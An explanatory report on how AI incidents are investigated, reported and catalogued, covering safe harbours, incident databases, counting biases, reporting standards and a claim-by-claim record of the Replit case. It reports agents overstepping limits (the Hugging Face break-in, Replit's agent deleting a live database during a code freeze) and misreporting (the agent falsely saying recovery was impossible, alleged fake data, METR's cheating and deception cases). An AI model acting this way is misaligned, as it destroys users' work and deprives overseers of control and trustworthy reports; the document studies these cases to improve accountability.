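The case for compulsory investigations is strongest when developers control the scope of voluntary ones. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded its training methods and safeguards. LawAI wants California's Office of Emergency Services to be able to compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate specific questions, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish the findings. The NTSB has similar powers, but LawAI would give them to an existing agency instead of creating a board.

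An emergency management agency would have to hire experts on language models, many of whom have worked for the companies or have friends there. California has started to build a supply of qualified outsiders. A law signed in September creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations and sets independence and transparency standards for AI auditors. But the law has these organisations review models for safety risks, which is a different task from reconstructing what 1,200 agents did in a week. A certified reviewer would still need the power to obtain evidence.

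Selecting incidents to investigate is also difficult because the facts that make one serious may emerge only during the investigation. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, learned only after their first visit how little of the activity they had seen. A rule based on proven harm would have missed that case, but a rule requiring a full investigation of every uninstructed action would also send expert teams to minor incidents, such as 20 visa applications left unprocessed.

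A workable trigger for an investigation might be that an AI system gained access to someone else's computers without permission, or escaped its developer's controls and could not be promptly stopped. The Hugging Face break-in would meet this test, but the visa applications would not, because the State Department's form was open to the public. For smaller cases, the law could require the developer to preserve the evidence and answer written questions. Officials could open an investigation later if the same failure kept happening.

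The investigator would also need some freedom to publish. GovAI observes that the EU regime requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. In California, incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed account might identify the company even if it were anonymous, so officials may feel they have to leave out the most useful details.

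### Does a safe harbour reward candour or shield wrongdoing?

A safe harbour promises a company lighter penalties, or none, if it reports its own failure. The argument for one is that a candid report exposes the company to legal risk. As Hoefer points out, an account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

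A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation to stay silent can be. Suppose an incident would cost a company *L* in damages and fines if it became known, and that failing to report it adds a further penalty *F*. If the chance of being found out is *D*, a company that cares only about money will report when *L* is less than *D* × (*L* + *F*), or

*D* > *L* / (*L* + *F*).

If *L* is $10 million and *F* is $1 million (the most SB 53 allows for one violation), the company will report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10/11, or about 91%. A safe harbour that halved *L* for companies that report would lower this threshold to 5/11, or about 45%. Raising *F*, the penalty for silence, to $12 million would have about the same effect without reducing *L*.

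Legislators who worry about shielding wrongdoers can instead raise *D* by protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 already bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who are responsible for managing critical safety risks and who report dangers or violations. Real companies care about their reputations as well as money, which may be why Anthropic reported the visa applications without a safe harbour. That example is weak evidence about worse incidents, though, because companies that stayed silent about theirs do not appear in the record.

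Heavy penalties for failing to report incidents may discourage a company from looking hard for them, since it cannot report what it has not noticed. This is the best argument for offering some protection, and it matters more for AI than for aviation because a company may be the only party able to find an incident in its own transcripts.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would give companies a safe harbour from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which is narrower than protection from liability for the incident itself. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. The EU's current rule gives companies less protection than either proposal. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the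 EU AI Act*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That does not stop a regulator from investigating the facts reported.

US aviation has a tested rule that protects pilots who report their own violations. The Federal Aviation Administration waives its penalty for a pilot who reports a violation to NASA's confidential system within 10 days, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that promptly reported an unexpected action by an agent, but it would not protect one that had knowingly switched off its safeguards or one that, like Cruise, reported a crash but left out the worst part.

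It is harder to decide how to treat a company that was careless but honest. If full protection had existed in July and OpenAI had qualified for it, California might have been unable to sue in November, and the public would have lost any evidence from that case. Hugging Face had also detected the break-in and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its models were responsible, so a waiver would have produced little information. A safe harbour could exclude incidents that someone else has already discovered.

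A safe harbour could also leave victims' claims alone and bar only the report from use in court, as US law does with the NTSB's conclusions. Plaintiffs would then need the original logs to prove their case, so this is fair only if the company has to keep them. If a state adopted a safe harbour before fixing its retention rules, plaintiffs would lose the report as evidence and might not have the logs either.

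## What do AI incident databases record, and how far can they be trusted?

California, New York and the EU keep companies' incident reports confidential, so most of what the public can look up about AI incidents comes from databases that outsiders compile, largely from news reports. Researchers and journalists also use these databases to count incidents and look for trends. This is riskier than looking up a single case, because the totals depend heavily on what the editors or their software happened to find.

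### How four lists find and admit incidents

The AI Incident Database depends mostly on people. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to ask:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help cause the event?
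4. Was there harm or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

Editors normally reject forecasts, general criticism of a product, and errors that nobody acted on. A chatbot outage doesn't qualify as an incident just because thousands of people complained about it.

Each entry in the AI Incident Database, called an incident ID, can hold many reports. If a regulator later investigates a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, the editor adds the regulator's notice to the existing entry. The number of IDs does not exactly match the number of events, because editors may give separate IDs to a disinformation campaign and a single video from it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put the number of reports in May at 6,173. By early September, the database had reached ID 1633.

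AIAAIC, a repository of "AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies", works in a similar way. Wei and Heim describe both as voluntary, crowdsourced databases that filter public submissions before publishing them. As its name suggests, AIAAIC also covers controversies and automated systems that may not use AI, so its totals are not comparable with those of the other lists.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automated. Language models screen a news feed for qualifying events and write the entries. In early October 2026, the monitor held about 18,100 entries, roughly 11 times as many as the AI Incident Database.

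METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and narrower. In June 2026, it listed 44 cases in which an AI agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its models, three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared two anonymously. METR sorts the cases into four tiers for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and four for deception. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the cases within each tier. Seven of the cases come from Anthropic's document on Opus 4.7, so the model probably scores some of its own behaviour.

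| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where cases come from | Public submissions and editors' research | A commercial news feed | METR's tests, company publications and private disclosures |
| Who admits a case | A human editor | Two OpenAI models | METR, with an AI agent searching public documents |
| Who merges reports of one event | A human editor | The news service's software, then another OpenAI model | Rarely an issue with 44 cases |
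| Who adds labels | Humans and software | An OpenAI model | METR and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Who checks that it happened | Nobody, beyond requiring a supporting source | Nobody | METR, for the 18 cases from its own tests |

### From a news story to an entry

On 28 August 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published figures from its Loss of Control Observatory. According to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds the observatory, which collects posts on X by users who describe AI systems acting outside their control. It logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June.

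By the next day, the story had an entry in the OECD monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the process, as it stood in September 2025:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event and tags the groups that concern AI.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each group and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
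3. The same models classify each article from its text. If most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event takes theirs.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and labels from three articles by high-ranking outlets.
5. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The resulting entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), records more than 300 alleged incidents as one. Its machine-written justification lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, but the page's only harm labels are "public interest" and "psychological". Anyone who filters the monitor by type of harm relies on these labels.

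An editor at the AI Incident Database would probably not have accepted the story as an incident, because Atherton and McGregor exclude most aggregate claims that editors cannot break down into identifiable events. The editor could still have logged the pattern as an "issue", the database's term for a hazard, and created separate entries for any posts that gave enough detail.

The two databases also treat later news differently. The OECD monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that the monitor is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. A fatal crash, the recall that follows, the family's lawsuit and the verdict could therefore become four incidents in the monitor, though they should be one in the AI Incident Database.

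The monitor's size is therefore a poor measure of how much it covers, and its rate of growth is also unclear. The OECD puts the daily yield at around 10 incidents and hazards in one part of its description and at an average of 30 in another. The total rose from about 17,048, when the newest entry was from 16 September, to about 18,100, when the newest was from 4 October, which is nearly 60 a day. Some of that growth may come from older events, because the OECD has also been reprocessing those from before November 2024.

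### Difficulties for editors and errors by classifiers

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems editors faced with a database of about 750 incidents. One problem was deciding when an incident happened. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm became part of the decisions, and the harm continued long afterwards because many children went into foster care. The editors also had to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family.

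Repeated failures caused a similar problem. Investigations often group crashes without giving the details an editor would need to separate them, so one entry covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Harms to society were even harder to handle. YouTube reportedly recommended videos alleging election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result, but it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed.

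Paeth and colleagues also found that people labelling the same incident sometimes disagreed. Better definitions and examples reduced the differences but did not remove them. Some facts were unavailable, and the editors expected this to continue even if the law made reporting compulsory, because logs may be inadequate or destroyed. One of the database's labelling schemes deals with missing facts by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and quoting the text behind it. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total, had labels under that scheme.

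Human editors also make ordinary mistakes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a new entry about Google's failure to send urgent warnings of the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and dates it 3 February 2023, but the earthquake struck on 6 February. A three-day error hardly matters when counting incidents by year, but it would confuse an investigator trying to match the entry with Google's logs.

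Language models can label far more incidents than people can, but MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) acknowledges that they occasionally invent details and tend to cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale. If a model rates nearly every incident 3 or 4 out of 5 for severity, the ratings are of little use for finding the worst cases. MIT's researchers began a pilot study comparing the model's ratings with a consensus of human experts. This is a sensible test of agreement, but it cannot show whether the underlying news story was true, since both sets of ratings could be based on the same false report.

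The makers of a classification tool described on the AI Incident Database site also admit that it still misclassifies some incidents. The tool stores a short reason for each decision so that people can look for mistakes. Those reasons also need checking, as the OECD monitor's claim about injuries shows.

### Why some harms fill the lists

Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 IDs. Atherton's groupings show which kinds of harm are easiest to find:

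| Kind of incident | New IDs |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and other misuse of synthetic media | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
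| Public-sector decisions and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

The counts of 27 entries on scams and five on jobs, pricing and profiling are weak evidence about which harm is more common, because some harms are easier to discover than others. A deepfake advertisement has to reach the public to work, so journalists can see it too. Invented citations appear in court files, where opposing lawyers have good reason to look for them. But job applicants rarely learn that software gave them a low score, which may be why there are so few entries in the second group.

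Language and geography have a similar effect. At least 15 of the 148 new IDs, about a tenth, concern Kosovo, which has roughly 0.02% of the world's population. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted a search through older local coverage. Most of the Kosovo incidents had received little or no attention abroad. Kosovo probably doesn't have an unusual number of AI incidents. A similar search of the local press in other small countries might find just as many, but until someone does it, those countries will look safer than Kosovo.

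Journalists' attention also shifts between subjects. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, while others decline or come and go. A theme's share can fall because other subjects became more newsworthy, even if the harm is as common as before. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could be simply because journalists are writing more about AI products and investment.

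The bias from companies' silence is the hardest to correct because outsiders often have no other source. Nearly half the cases in METR's list come from Anthropic's publications, but this partly reflects how much Anthropic publishes, and a company that disclosed nothing would look better. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. METR also listed only 18 of the more than 100 instances of cheating it found in its own tests, choosing those it considered most interesting after a quick review.

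### How reporting can create a trend

Suppose there are 2,000 AI incidents a year and the news reports 5% of them. A database built from the news will add 100 incidents that year. If the reporting rate rises to 10% the following year, it will add 200, and incidents will appear to have doubled although only the reporting changed. The database could even show an increase when incidents are falling. If the true number dropped to 1,500 while the reporting rate doubled, the database would add 150 incidents, up from 100 the year before.

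Editors' effort changes the totals in the same way. The AI Incident Database added 101 IDs between August and October 2025, 108 in the next three months and, judging by the numbering, 109 in the three after that. The latest batch has 148, an increase of 36%. Without the 15 from Kosovo, the increase would be 22%. Other entries in the batch also come from editors working through older reports, including one about a scam that the database dates to 2020.

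The Loss of Control Observatory's July incident count, which The Guardian reported, needs the same scrutiny. It changed as news outlets repeated it. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 306 incidents in July and 158 in June, a rise of 93.67%, which its headline misprints as 93.76%. The Independent Uganda's *Number of AI agents going out of control peaks in July* (2026), a story from the Russian news agency TASS about The Guardian's article, puts the July figure at more than 330. It also credits the study to AISI, which only funded the observatory.

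If the counts of 158 for June and 306 for July are correct, the increase is too large to be random variation, since monthly counts of this size would typically vary by fewer than 20 if incidents were independent. But June may be a misleading baseline. Sina gives the total for 2026 as 1,664. If that total ends in July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each, so June was unusually quiet and July was only about 28% above the earlier average. If the total includes part of August, the earlier average would be lower and July's rise above it larger.

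The cause of the increase is harder to establish. AI agents may have misbehaved more often, more people may have used them, or users may have become more willing to post about problems. News of the break-in at Hugging Face that month could have encouraged people to share their own stories. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua (2026), the observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly.

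Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases, and that the observatory thinks it is undercounting. The observatory is probably right, since it only counts an incident if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on one platform. But it could miss most incidents every month and still exaggerate the increase, if it missed a smaller share in July than in other months.

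One check would be to count ordinary complaints about the same AI tools on X, such as posts about slow replies. If these also doubled in July, greater use or more posting would be a likely explanation for the rise in reported incidents. A better check would be to divide the number of incidents by the number of tasks agents carried out, but only the companies have the task figure. The observatory's count is good evidence that hundreds of people reported this kind of behaviour in July, but only weak evidence that AI systems became twice as likely to misbehave.

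### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they cannot count directly. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

The same calculation works with two incident lists. Suppose that one list has 300 incidents from a given year, another has 200, and 60 appear on both. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is

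300 / 0.3 = (300 × 200) / 60 = 1,000.

The two lists together contain 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so the estimate implies that both missed another 560. Chance alone gives this estimate a margin of error of nearly 200.

The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. AI incident databases break this assumption because they draw on the same news. Both lists will probably include an incident reported around the world, and both will miss one that no journalist hears about. The lists therefore overlap more than the method assumes, which makes its estimate of the total number of incidents too low.

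Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, but only 500 make the news, and both lists rely entirely on the news. The first list has 300 of the 500 and the second has 200. If inclusion in one list is independent of inclusion in the other, about 120 incidents will appear on both. The formula then gives 300 × 200 / 120 = 500, which is only the number of incidents in the news, because the other 500 don't affect the calculation.

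Failing to match entries for the same incident makes the estimate too high. If the two lists share 60 incidents but the researcher misses 20 of the matches because their titles and dates differ, the apparent overlap is 40 and the estimate rises to 1,500. Different definitions also inflate the estimate, because an event that qualifies for only one list can never appear on both. Before comparing the lists, a researcher would have to remove hazards from the OECD monitor, for example, and merge any entries that describe the same event.

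The estimate would be more reliable if the second list did not depend on the news. A hospital's patient complaints or an insurer's claims would be good candidates, although a widely reported incident might also prompt more people to complain.

### Crash reports that companies must file

The US federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, avoided some of these problems in June 2021 by ordering makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report certain crashes. The order applies if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not it caused the crash. NHTSA publishes the data, so a minor robotaxi collision can enter the public record even if no journalist covers it.

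The AI Incident Database is far more selective. At least nine of its 148 new IDs concern robotaxis, compared with the hundreds of automated-driving crashes that companies report to NHTSA in a year. Some of the nine would not belong in NHTSA's data because they do not describe crashes. In Austin, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and in Phoenix, another entered light-rail tracks, prompting its passenger to get out. A database with broader criteria can include some of the harms that compulsory reporting misses because regulators did not anticipate them.

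NHTSA's data also has limits of its own:

- **Duplicates:** a vehicle's manufacturer and its operator may both report the same crash, so the number of reports can exceed the number of crashes.
- **Uneven detection:** a carmaker whose vehicles automatically transmit crash data will learn about more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. For driver assistance, the company with the best data can therefore look the least safe.
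- **Secrecy:** companies can ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential business information, including the description of what happened.
- **Changing rules:** in 2025, NHTSA relaxed some requirements, including those for minor property damage. A later fall in reports could be due to the new rules rather than safer cars.
- **No mileage:** the order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive.

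The missing mileage matters most for judging safety. Suppose crashes rise from 100 to 300 in a year, while the distance driven rises from 10 million miles to 50 million. The crash rate has fallen from 10 to 6 per million miles. McGregor's slides also distinguish harm from exposure, and give automated cars as an example of a technology that is becoming safer per mile while companies deploy it more widely. Researchers can combine NHTSA's reports with the mileage that some companies publish, but they then depend on those companies for the mileage figures.

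One advantage of a legal duty to report is that NHTSA can penalise a company for an incomplete report, as it did with Cruise. The people who run a voluntary database can't penalise a company even if it sends them nothing.

### Why companies and governments contribute so little

McGregor attributes companies' reluctance to report incidents mainly to product liability. Anyone claiming damages has to establish a harm, and an incident report describes one in writing. McGregor cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome.

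Companies collect some of the same information as incident databases, but under other names, such as user complaints, bug reports and "model flaws". McGregor recommends that companies keep internal incident records and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements. This might make products safer, but it would do little to help outside investigators. If lawyers control the records, a company may have more grounds to withhold them.

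The explanation is plausible, though fear of liability does not always keep companies silent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed serious failures by their own models. But California sued OpenAI within four months of the break-in at Hugging Face, which gives other companies a reason to be less candid.

McGregor argues that governments can collect reports of security flaws fairly easily because companies also benefit from knowing about them. The cybersecurity industry already has a shared public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reports of harm are politically harder to collect because they can increase the liability of powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, had to fight for its authority to gather and publish data on dangerous products, and that authority remains contested.

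McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and expand later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of terms and create a path towards federal reporting. Starting with security is politically realistic, but it would leave out many of the harms that news-based databases already miss, such as biased hiring software. Governments could also begin with their own systems. According to McGregor's slides, governments use AI extensively, so they have a direct interest in recording its failures.

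Wei and Heim cite a US directory of dam safety incidents as an example of what more cooperation could produce. The directory includes material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections, whereas most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied have reporting systems beyond independent databases.

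The best argument for the existing databases is that their individual entries can be useful even when their totals are not. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. A hospital that plans to use a chatbot can look up how similar systems have failed and test for the same problems. A lawyer or investigator can find earlier cases involving a particular product and follow the links to the original documents.

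Databases also preserve evidence. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to save the full text of a source without rewriting it, which helps if the news site later changes the article or closes. For incidents outside the international news, such as those in Kosovo, an entry may be the only record most foreign researchers find.

Atherton warns that clusters of entries in the AI Incident Database do not measure how often harms occur. That warning is a better guide to using the database than McGregor's description of it as "the world's standard measure" of AI's real-world harms. A journalist can safely write that the database contains 27 new entries on scams and impersonation. To write that such scams are increasing, the journalist would need other evidence, such as records from a bank that has tracked fraud in the same way for several years.

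## How should an incident be recorded when parts of it stay unknown?

Incident records often attach one label to a whole event. The AI Incident Database, for example, applies "alleged" to the whole event in its entry on the Kargu-2 drone, although some claims about the drone are much better supported than others. Standards bodies are deciding which fields an incident report should contain, but the formats published so far have no field for recording uncertainty.

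### What the reporting standards can express

The OECD's format comes from Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible fields from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal on product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system is related to the incident;
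- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The fields for the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation behind it are optional. This helps people who know only part of what happened, but readers can't tell from a blank field whether the submitter lacked the information, forgot to enter it or found conflicting accounts.

The mandatory field on the AI system's role offers choices such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", but not "unknown". Someone reporting the Minab strike would therefore have to pick an answer the evidence does not support or write an explanation under "other". Submitters also state their own connection to the event, for example as a user or an employee of the developer, which helps readers judge their interests. But the format has no fields for how a source knows what they claim,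 whether two supporting documents are independent, or whether the company disputes the account. Submitters can put all this in the description, but researchers could not easily filter thousands of reports by it.

According to McGregor, the OECD's work prompted two further standards. ETSI, a European standards organisation for information technology, published the first in March 2026. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a decentralised way for databases, governments and companies to share incident data. The second part turns the OECD's fields into a machine-readable record and adds one mandatory field, a version number. This number identifies the version of the specification, so an editor cannot use it to show that an entry has changed.

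ETSI's version could make doubt even harder to express. Its text allows a free-form answer about the AI system's role, but its schema, the set of rules a program uses to check a record, permits only six answers, so a program that enforced it would reject "unknown". The printed schema also lists "incident" twice as a severity level, omits the OECD's "disaster", and lacks some of the commas its data format requires, so developers will have to repair it before using it.

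The second standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is still a draft. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation by the project's editor, Garris, gives a target date of October 2027 and counts 36 data elements in the working draft. One of the draft's five categories, "incident analysis", might include a way to record uncertainty, but the presentation does not list the elements. The drafters want to stay compatible with the OECD's format, and they could add optional fields for uncertainty without losing that compatibility.

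These formats are arguably reasonable for first reports, which have to be short and come before the investigation. But databases keep first reports for years, and readers may treat them as findings. Submitters can use the mandatory field for supporting material to link to a more detailed record.

### A record made of separate claims

That more detailed record could divide the incident into claims and give the evidence for each one. The format below combines practices from UN fact-finding, intelligence analysis, accident investigation and incident databases, but it is not an existing standard.

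| Field | What the editor enters | Existing practice it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that could be true or false by itself, marked as verification or attribution | The NTSB's separate findings on the operator, the company and the software |
| Source | The person or document that first made the claim, with an archived copy | The AI Incident Database's preference for recoverable documents |
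| How the source knows | Saw it, read a log, heard it from someone else or inferred it | The Libya panel's preference for first-hand witnesses |
| Independence | Whether any other source could know this without relying on the first | OHCHR's advice to seek two more independent sources |
| Probability and confidence | How likely the claim is and, separately, how good the evidence is | ODNI's rules for intelligence analysts |
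| Reply | The affected party's answer, or the date the editor asked for one | UN panels' opportunity to reply; comments appended to air accident reports |
| Last checked | The date an editor last looked for newer evidence | The Libya panel's updates to earlier findings |

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from instructions in ordinary language. On 18 July, he wrote on X that the agent had deleted the app's database during a "code freeze", a period in which he had told it to change nothing.

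Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had "deleted data from the production database", meaning the live one. In the post NDTV quoted, he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to determine what had happened. NDTV itself wrote that the agent had deleted a "code base", which would mean software rather than data.

A claim-by-claim record of the case might look like this:

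| Claim | Source and how it knows | Independent support | Probability | Confidence | Replit's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin, who was using it | Masad, whose company ran the service | Almost certain (95–99%) | High | Confirmed |
| Lemkin had told it to change nothing | Lemkin, and the agent's messages in his screenshots | None | Very likely (80–95%) | Moderate | Acknowledged complaints about code freezes |
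| It deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles | Lemkin's company, SaaStr, which does not explain the count | None | Likely (55–80%) | Low | – |
| Restoring the data was impossible | The agent | None; Lemkin got the data back | Almost no chance (1–5%) | High | Said that backups existed |
| The agent invented data to hide the deletion | Press accounts of Lemkin's posts | None | Unlikely (20–45%) | Low | – |
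| It deleted the data because it "panicked" | The agent | None | Undetermined | – | – |

A dash under Replit's reply means the press accounts quote no reply on that point. The probabilities are judgements, and another editor might choose different ones.

The record lists the deletion as verified and attributes it to Replit's agent, mostly because Masad admitted it against his company's interest. But he was responding to Lemkin's post and did not describe what his staff had checked, so his account may not be fully independent of Lemkin's.

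The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database. Later that day he wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback function that covered database changes. The agent's statement was therefore false, but that doesn't establish that it was a lie. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have made up an answer.

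Lemkin wrote that "Replit" had assured him a rollback was impossible. He meant the agent, but an editor could easily take this for a statement by the company's staff.

It is still unclear who recovered the data. Lemkin credited the rollback function, while Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes a Fast Company article reporting that Replit recovered it. These accounts may all describe the same event, since a user can start a restore that the company's system carries out. An editor can record the recovery as almost certain and mark the method as disputed.

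Lemkin also complained that the agent had produced fake data and fake reports. An SFist (2025) headline placed the cover-up after the deletion, but the timeline in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the fake data to 17 July, before the deletion. If TechTarget is right, the agent may have been hiding bugs, but it could not have been hiding the deletion.

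heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation that it ran the command "npm run db:push" because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. This is a model's account of its own behaviour, so it is a lead to check rather than testimony about the cause. It also leaves open why the database appeared empty before the agent ran the command. Either something had already emptied it or the agent had misread it. In many software projects, a command with this name changes a database's structure to match the code and can delete data as a side effect, so the agent may not have been trying to delete anything.

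The database log might show when the records disappeared and which command removed them. No such log is public, and The Stack notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It is also unclear which model was running. The Stack describes a combination of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but heise online reports that Lemkin had apparently switched to Sonnet 4 by then.

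The record should list the missing evidence, as the investigators of Flight MH370 did when they could not determine a cause. AI Investigations, a public collection of case files and guidance, marked the Replit case "no investigation published" when its maintainer last reviewed the site on 11 June 2026. An editor who repeats that statement should include the date, because Replit may have published its promised postmortem since.

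The harm also needs a separate row. heise online reports that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr says "100+" hours were spent building the app before the deletion. Lemkin got the data back, so much of that work may have survived.

### Corrections without erasing history

The claim that Lemkin's data was unrecoverable was disproved within hours, but it kept circulating. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still described a deletion "without warning or rollback" after the rollback had worked. If an editor deleted the false claim from the record, someone who found it in that article would have nothing to check it against. It is more useful to keep the claim, mark it as false, and add the date and the evidence.

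Editors need to treat three situations differently:

- **A correction** replaces a wrong detail. The old wording stays visible in the entry's history, with the date, the reason and the name of the editor who changed it.
- **A retraction** withdraws a claim whose support has collapsed, for example because a document was forged. The claim stays in the record with a notice, but no longer counts in the database's totals.
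- **A dispute** means that an affected party contests a claim and the evidence does not settle it. The editor records both positions and what each is based on.

An editor should always record a denial in the reply field, but should change the probability only if the denial is informative. Otherwise a company could weaken any entry by objecting to it. If Replit had denied the deletion and released a database log showing that the agent never ran the command, an editor would have had good reason to lower the probability, but much less reason if Replit had issued only a denial.

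CVE, the shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities, already works roughly this way. Its editors can tag an entry as disputed, and a rejected entry keeps its number so nobody mistakes it for a new one. Scientific journals usually leave retracted papers online with a notice.

Each entry also needs its own version number. Researchers can download the whole AI Incident Database, so a study may rely on wording that editors have since changed. With a version number, a reader can find the text the researchers used.

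Editors should still delete some information from an entry's history, such as a victim's home address or the name of a wrongly accused employee. They can replace it with a dated note describing the kind of information they removed. This makes the history slightly less complete, but keeping the details visible would repeat the harm.

### Can volunteers maintain such records?

A claim-by-claim record takes much longer to write than a summary. If an editor spent ten minutes on each of six claims, each incident would take an hour. The AI Incident Database's latest three-month batch of 148 IDs would then take 148 hours, or about 11 hours a week, not counting time to recheck old entries. This estimate is probably low for cases like Replit's, where the sources conflict. The database's labels for technical causes were already far from complete when Paeth and colleagues wrote, which also suggests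 that editors would struggle to keep up with the extra work.

Editors could therefore use the full format only for incidents where claims differ in strength and a mistake would matter, such as those involving a death, a named culprit or a widely cited claim. A case with an invented citation in a court filing and a signed admission may need only two rows. Submitters could fill in the source fields, and a language model could draft the rest. An editor would still have to check the draft, given the errors in the OECD's automated entries.

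### Would it increase the risk of a defamation suit?

The operator of an incident database may be sued for publishing a false and damaging claim about a company or a person. Adding "allegedly" is not a complete defence, because courts often treat repeating an accusation as making it. The risk varies by country. In the United States, a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. In England, the publisher usually has to prove that the claim was true or rely on another defence, such as public interest.

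Marking a claim "low confidence" makes readers less likely to take it as a statement of fact, but a defamation plaintiff in the United States might cite the label as evidence that the editor had serious doubts and published anyway. Editors can reduce this risk by attributing each claim precisely, asking for a reply, and leaving out weakly supported accusations against individuals. In the Replit case, an editor could safely write that the agent gave Lemkin false information about recovery and that Masad confirmed the deletion. Writing that Replit lied to a customer would be much riskier, and the evidence does not support it.

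Even with better record-keeping, the people who run a small database may drop a true claim because they cannot afford a lawyer. An archived source and a documented request for comment would, however, make a threatened lawsuit easier to answer.

### Are the confidence labels falsely precise?

Nobody can calculate the probability that the agent's alleged cover-up happened as described. A range of 20–45% is a guess that can look like a measurement, and two editors may read the same evidence differently.

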